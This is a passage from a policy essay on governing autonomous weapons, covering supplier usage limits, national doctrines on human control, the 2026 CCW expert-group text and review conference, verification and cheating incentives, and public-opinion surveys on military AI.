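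But nobody elected Anthropic, and voters can't remove its managers. If a company could switch off a system during a battle, soldiers might die because of a decision by people who don't answer for the war. The company would also gain some trigger authority, which is part of Forethought's worry about exclusive control of advanced AI. Bondar and Mande conclude that the military should own its main software for directing drones, so it doesn't depend on "CEO-level decisions".

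This objection is much stronger against a hidden off-switch than against a contract term, because a government can read the term before signing and buy from someone else if it dislikes it. The Pentagon can reasonably demand that no supplier be able to disable a weapon in use, but that doesn't mean a supplier must agree in advance to every use the law permits.

A supplier's limit is a weak safeguard. If any one of five companies can provide a suitable model, all five have to refuse for a limit to hold. The June memorandum directs the Pentagon to bring in models from several suppliers. It also orders agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Exceptions can last no more than a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects those policies to become contract requirements, which would make it costly for any other company to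 copy Anthropic. If Americans want the two limits to last, Congress will have to write them into law.

### What other countries promise

The British defence ministry's policy uses a stricter-sounding phrase, calling for "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", while its rules for AI projects use "appropriate human oversight". The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists these phrases alongside the American wording and NATO's principle of "appropriate levels of judgment and care". All of them include "appropriate", which leaves the amount of human involvement open. None requires a person to approve every attack or limits how many weapons one person commands.

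How Britain applies the phrase therefore matters more than its wording. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, raises concerns about human control in Britain's plans and criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, even the ministry can't tell whether its oversight was appropriate.

In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, China called some autonomous weapons "unacceptable", which looks like a ban. It listed five characteristics of these weapons: they are lethal, no human intervenes at any point in the task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill regardless of the target or circumstances, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. China said other autonomous weapons can be acceptable if they stay under human control.

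Hardly any real weapon would have all five features on China's list. A drone that picks its own targets would not be covered if it had an off-switch or if its software stayed fixed after launch. No commander would want a weapon that nobody could stop and that attacked regardless of the target, so China would give up very little by renouncing one. The American directive formally permits more, but it also requires officials to review and test particular weapons before troops receive them. China hasn't published a comparable procedure, so outsiders have only its general promise of human control.

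## Negotiating an international rule

A government that restrains its own forces can't be sure that its rivals will do the same, which is the main reason to want a treaty. Governments have discussed one mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which 128 countries have ratified. Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) describes the CCW as a framework, adopted in 1980, to which members add protocols. Each of the five protocols bans or restricts one kind of weapon, such as lasers designed to blind people, and the latest dates from 2003.

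Members decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if any one of them objects. The convention has a cooperation count of 128 and a refusal count of one, using the same method as for the five launch officers. If each member had an independent 1 percent chance of objecting, a proposal would pass only about 28 percent of the time. Real objections tend to come from the states with the most to lose, so they aren't random.

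One argument for requiring consensus is that a protocol without Russia and the United States would leave out two of the armies most likely to use these weapons. But consensus also allows a state that wants no rule to take part in negotiations for years and then block agreement at the end.

### Thirteen years to a draft

The members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, began informal meetings in 2014 and set up a group of government experts in 2016. In 2023 they told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The instrument could be a treaty or a voluntary code, so states could negotiate its content before deciding whether it would bind them.

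The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text" and revised it as the talks went on, including its wording on human control. The experts held 30 days of formal meetings over three years and adopted their report on 4 September 2026.

| Version | What it said about human control |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Banned the use of autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement" |
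| December 2025 | Called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in a part separate from existing law |
| July 2026 | Required "human judgement and control", with four specific measures |
| September 2026 | Required "control and human judgment" |

The first row comes from Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and the second comes from the draft itself, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*. The chair moved the requirement to put it with the rules specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

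Delegates argued over the last change, from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment", because it affects whether the control has to be human. Under the new wording, it could be a timer or a boundary in the software. Israel welcomed the new order because the old one suggested "ongoing human control over the operation of the system", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate. Britain said that human mechanisms were only one part of the controls an army needs. Portugal wanted the text to make clear that control is inherently human, and Greece accepted the new order because it thought the rest of the paragraph made that clear.

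### What the text would require

The adopted report classes weapons and the technology that operates with them as a lethal autonomous weapon system if together they can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Aurel Sari, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the full definition.

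Hours before the group adopted the text, the chair read out his understanding of it. He said that a system's capabilities matter, regardless of what its designers intended. He also said that "specific group of targets", a phrase that seems to exempt some weapons, means a group that the people planning the attack have selected themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon that selects its own targets within a general class is not exempt, according to the United Nations transcript of the meeting. The table applies his explanation to the main arrangements for control.

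| System | Does the definition cover it? |
|---|---|
| Drone that can't fire until an operator approves the target | No |
| Drone with both an approval mode and an automatic mode | Yes, even if its crew uses only the approval mode |
| Drone that fires unless an operator cancels | Yes |
| Drones sent against one tank formation that scouts have found | Apparently not |
| Software that ranks targets for an officer | Not by itself |

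The text doesn't seem to require either approval or a veto for the weapons it covers. Earlier in the talks, the chair had asked delegates whether people could exercise control "before the system autonomously selects and engages a target", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Many delegates think so. Canada said in the final week that people could act before or during an attack, and that their control could be direct or indirect. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text doesn't require constant direct control.

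Ireland proposed a rule closer to a veto, under which people would have kept the ability to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that this was impossible for air defence, where missiles arrive within seconds. That is a fair objection to a rule covering every weapon, but a rule could exempt missile defence and still cover drones that search for hours, where the objection is weak.

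The exemption for a specific group of targets has the same weakness as the one in the American directive, because a formation can scatter before the drones arrive.

Decision-support software such as Maven falls outside the definition as long as an officer has to order each strike, however quickly the officer does it. But Sari shows that the definition might cover it if an army connects it to weapons that can fire on their own. Earlier drafts covered only components "functionally integrated" with the weapon, the way a launcher is part of a missile battery. The final wording requires only that components operate together. In a network, one sensor might find a target today and another tomorrow, so the "system" would keep changing. The chair said the new wording meant the same as the old, but Sari doubts this.

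Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether each new weapon is lawful. If target-finding software counted as part of a weapon, states might have to review it too. Sari thinks it is unclear whether the negotiators intended this.

### Bans for some weapons, limits for the rest

The draft follows what diplomats call the two-tier approach, which bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the others. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls this a valuable framework.

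So far the bans add little to existing law. The December 2025 version prohibited using autonomous weapons to attack civilians, which the law of war already forbids with any weapon. It also barred states from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that can't comply with that law, except for the few they need for training and for developing countermeasures. One ban in the July 2026 draft covered weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires.

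The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants to go further. Since 2021 it has recommended two bans, on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. For the rest it recommends four kinds of limit:

- **Targets:** only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.
- **Duration, area and scale:** small enough for a person to judge the particular attack.
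- **Situations:** places where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- **Supervision:** a person who can watch the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) uses the example of a bus to explain the limit on targets. Unlike a tank, a civilian bus is a lawful target only while an army is using it to carry soldiers. By the time an autonomous weapon finds the bus, it may be carrying civilians again.

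To ban the targeting of people, the ICRC proposed prohibiting weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines defines them in the same words. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also warns that police forces might acquire these weapons once armies had them.

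The July draft contained neither the ban on targeting people nor the limit to military objects, although earlier versions had included the limit. The chair's summary of the adopted report mentions neither. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the final text fell short of the progress made in the talks but was still good enough to negotiate from.

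The ICRC told delegates that the draft set no maximum area or duration, and that some of its measures required only that a user "can" impose limits. A commander who could set a one-hour timer but let the drone search for nine hours might therefore comply. The ICRC insisted that every measure on the list was compulsory for every autonomous weapon. Canada disagreed, saying that the measures were not cumulative obligations. Because the text's sponsors disagree so much about what it requires, its bans and definition are worth more than its list of measures.

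### Two more years

In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed turning the text into a treaty, with 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee handling the matter, then suggested 30 days spread over 2027 and 2028.

Automated Decision Research counted 76 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the text. Seventy of them were members of the convention, or 55 percent of its membership. It also counted 130 states that had favoured a binding treaty at some point. On 29 October, 163 states voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for negotiations on "an instrument", with 5 against and 9 abstaining. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) lists the five as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea.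 This proposal had the most support of the three but was also the vaguest, so the vote doesn't show that all 163 governments want to be bound.

*‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) draws on reports by Politico and NPR to describe the convention's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates carried on informally to get around the veto. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. The table combines these reports with what the governments said in September.

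| State | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Five more years of talks, on voluntary guidelines |
| Russia | No new rules; each state should choose its own methods of human control |
| China | More rules within the convention, under a mandate that everyone accepts |
| Britain | Build on the experts' report; reportedly against binding rules |
| France | A "hybrid document", binding in part |
| Germany | An "international instrument", which need not be a binding protocol |
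| Austria, Belgium and Ireland | A binding protocol, negotiated quickly |

China's position is the hardest to interpret. It welcomed the experts' report and backed new rules in principle, but a mandate that everyone accepts must also satisfy Russia and the United States. China can therefore support regulation without giving anything up while others block it.

A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters of a treaty softened their demands in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Negotiators announced a deal at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The expert group will "elaborate" an instrument under the law of war and report in 2028. The decision doesn't specify whether the instrument will be legally binding.

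The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement to hold more talks a "significant achievement", while the campaign Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story. Halfway through the week, the campaign had counted 98 states in favour of a binding treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to secure a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition, and CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names Israel as an opponent.

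A mandate to "elaborate" an agreement can lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted that convention five years later. This deal is weaker because it names only an instrument, not a convention. The members will also decide by consensus again when the experts report in 2028, so Russia and the United States keep the veto they had in November.

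### Would a treaty work?

Russia told the September meeting that the law of war already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing reason for additional limits. It added that such weapons could reduce harm to civilians. Russia is right that the law applies. A commander who sends a drone to attack civilians already commits a crime, and a new treaty wouldn't change that.

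The law doesn't settle how long a drone may search, or how much a person must know before launching it. One army could allow fifteen minutes and another nine hours, and both could claim to have taken every feasible precaution. Austria fears such a "myriad of national approaches". Deutscher Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a research paper for the German parliament, derives several criteria for effective human control from general principles, including predictability and a real chance to intervene, but other states don't have to accept them. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people with autonomous weapons would be new law, since a soldier who is fighting is a lawful target today, whatever weapon is used.

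**Nobody could verify compliance.** Two drones can be identical except for a software setting that makes one wait for a person's approval and lets the other fire on its own. An inspector who found every drone set to require approval could not tell whether the setting was changed the next day. The wreckage after a strike would not show whether a person had approved it, either. This is a strong objection to any treaty that relies on human approval.

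Some rules are easier to check than others. Ukrainian investigators took an object-recognition module from the Molniya drone that hit Zaporizhzhia and read its software. Finding profiles of human figures in such a module, on a drone with no working link to a pilot, would be good evidence that someone had broken a ban on targeting people. Limits on range or the number of warheads can be checked by examining the hardware. Armies have also mostly kept to the protocol on blinding lasers, which, like much of the law of war, has no inspectors. But they gave up less by renouncing those lasers than they would by renouncing autonomous drones.

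**Rivals would cheat.** How much this matters depends on what a country loses by keeping a rule that its rival breaks. Let B be the benefit to a country if both sides keep the rule, L its loss if it complies and the rival cheats, and q the chance that the rival complies. Compared with having no treaty, the country gains on average if

q × B > (1 − q) × L

which is the same as

q > L ÷ (B + L)

If the rule banned all autonomous guidance, an army facing heavy jamming might lose nine times as much from being cheated as it would gain from mutual restraint. It should then accept the rule only if it is more than 90 percent sure that its rival will comply. If the rule banned only autonomous attacks on people, and still allowed autonomous missile defence and attacks on tanks, the loss might be no bigger than the gain, and the threshold would be 50 percent. These numbers are invented, and the formula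 leaves out each side's own temptation to cheat, but the comparison still suggests that a narrow ban is much more likely to last than a broad one.

Events support the worry about rivals. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined. They had followed the treaty for years and left it openly. A party to the CCW can also leave with a year's notice, but if it is at war when the year ends, it stays bound until the war is over. This protects civilians from a sudden withdrawal, but it also gives a country that expects an invasion a reason not to sign.

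### Routes around the veto

States that want a treaty could negotiate it in a forum where no state has a veto, as others have done before. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade. Supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3. The treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster bombs also came from separate conferences of willing states.

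A treaty made this way binds only the states that join. The United States, Russia and China have stayed out of both the mine treaty and the cluster-bomb treaty. An autonomous weapons treaty without them could still influence suppliers and allies, and would give courts and campaigners a standard to cite, but it would do little for a Ukrainian town under attack by Russian drones.

The October resolution asked the members of the CCW to move to negotiations themselves. It did not move the talks to another forum, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind anyone. Russia would lose its veto in another forum, which helps explain why it says that discussing the matter anywhere else would be "counterproductive". The threat to take the talks elsewhere is probably the other states' best leverage before 2028.

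The United States and China, which have the most advanced military AI, could also make promises directly to each other. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a broader agreement. He said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported. None of the written statements released after the talks included this. China's account said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

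Such statements are quick to make, and they cover countries that would not join a treaty. They are also very loose, since a person who switched on a thousand drones and then left would still have taken part in a military decision. Unless both sides have written down the promise in the same words, officers have no clear rule to follow and a rival has no text to cite. The most useful next step would be a joint text that specifies which decisions it covers and what the person must be able to do.

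### What the public accepts

Governments that resist a treaty may not be defying their citizens, because survey answers depend on the question asked. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. The polling company Ipsos collected the answers in January 2026, and the researchers had registered their hypotheses beforehand. Respondents rated six military uses of AI.

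| | AI supports a human decision | AI acts with a human in the loop | AI acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-lethal** | Rated | Rated | Rated |
| **Lethal** | Rated | Rated | Rated; least support in all nine countries |

Support was higher for non-lethal uses than for lethal ones, and it fell as the AI did more by itself. Across all six uses, believing that AI in general is beneficial predicted support most strongly, followed by having a hawkish view of foreign policy. The belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for the use of lethal force without human control.

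Jungherr and colleagues were surprised to find that people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military uses. They suggest that some of these people regard AI as dangerous but necessary because rivals will have it. In Europe, distrust of Russia was also associated with higher support. These are correlations from a single point in time, so they can't show what would change anyone's mind.

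Løvold reports that in a poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, 94 percent of British respondents supported an international treaty to control AI weapons. The two surveys are compatible, because someone can accept most military AI but dislike machines that kill by themselves and want a treaty about them. But respondents didn't have to give anything up to support a treaty "to control" weapons, and the question doesn't mention a rival who cheats.

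The nine-country survey doesn't show whether people prefer human approval or a human veto. It covered a human in the loop and full autonomy, but none of the six uses was a weapon that attacks unless a person stops it. It also didn't cover whether people mind one person directing a thousand drones.

### Is a person involved, or how many?

The same gap appears in the negotiations. The chair's summary of the adopted report covers human judgment, risk, responsibility and accountability, but it doesn't mention a minimum number of people or a maximum number of weapons per person. The ICRC's proposals don't either.

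Two phrases in the drafts come close to addressing the concentration of trigger authority. One is a "chain of human command and control", which Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) discusses in a statement on accountability. But such a chain can consist of just a president, one loyal officer and a hundred drones. The other is the "number of engagements", a limit on how many attacks a weapon may make. The chair had dropped it by September, and Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked him to put it back. Allowing only one attack per activation would slow a lone commander down, but the same person could still launch a thousand attacks by making a thousand activations.

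The convention would also be the wrong treaty for protecting a crowd of protesters, because it applies to armed conflict and a 2001 amendment expressly excludes riots and other internal disturbances. In the final week of talks, Panama and Bangladesh wanted the text to refer to international law more broadly, which would bring in human rights. Britain and Canada preferred to refer to the law that applies in armed conflict, and the chair's summary uses their phrase. Even in a war, a drone that waits for the loyal officer's approval isn't an autonomous weapon under the definition.

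States have a selfish reason to want a limit on how large a force one person can activate. If one Russian colonel or one hacker could launch ten thousand drones at Poland, both governments would be in danger of a war that neither had chosen. Governments could agree to require two people from separate commands to activate any force above a certain size, and show each other how the procedure works. Inspectors would have as much trouble checking the software as under any other rule. But each government would want to follow this rule even if the other cheated, because it protects a leader from his own officers, though it would do nothing to restrain the leader himself.
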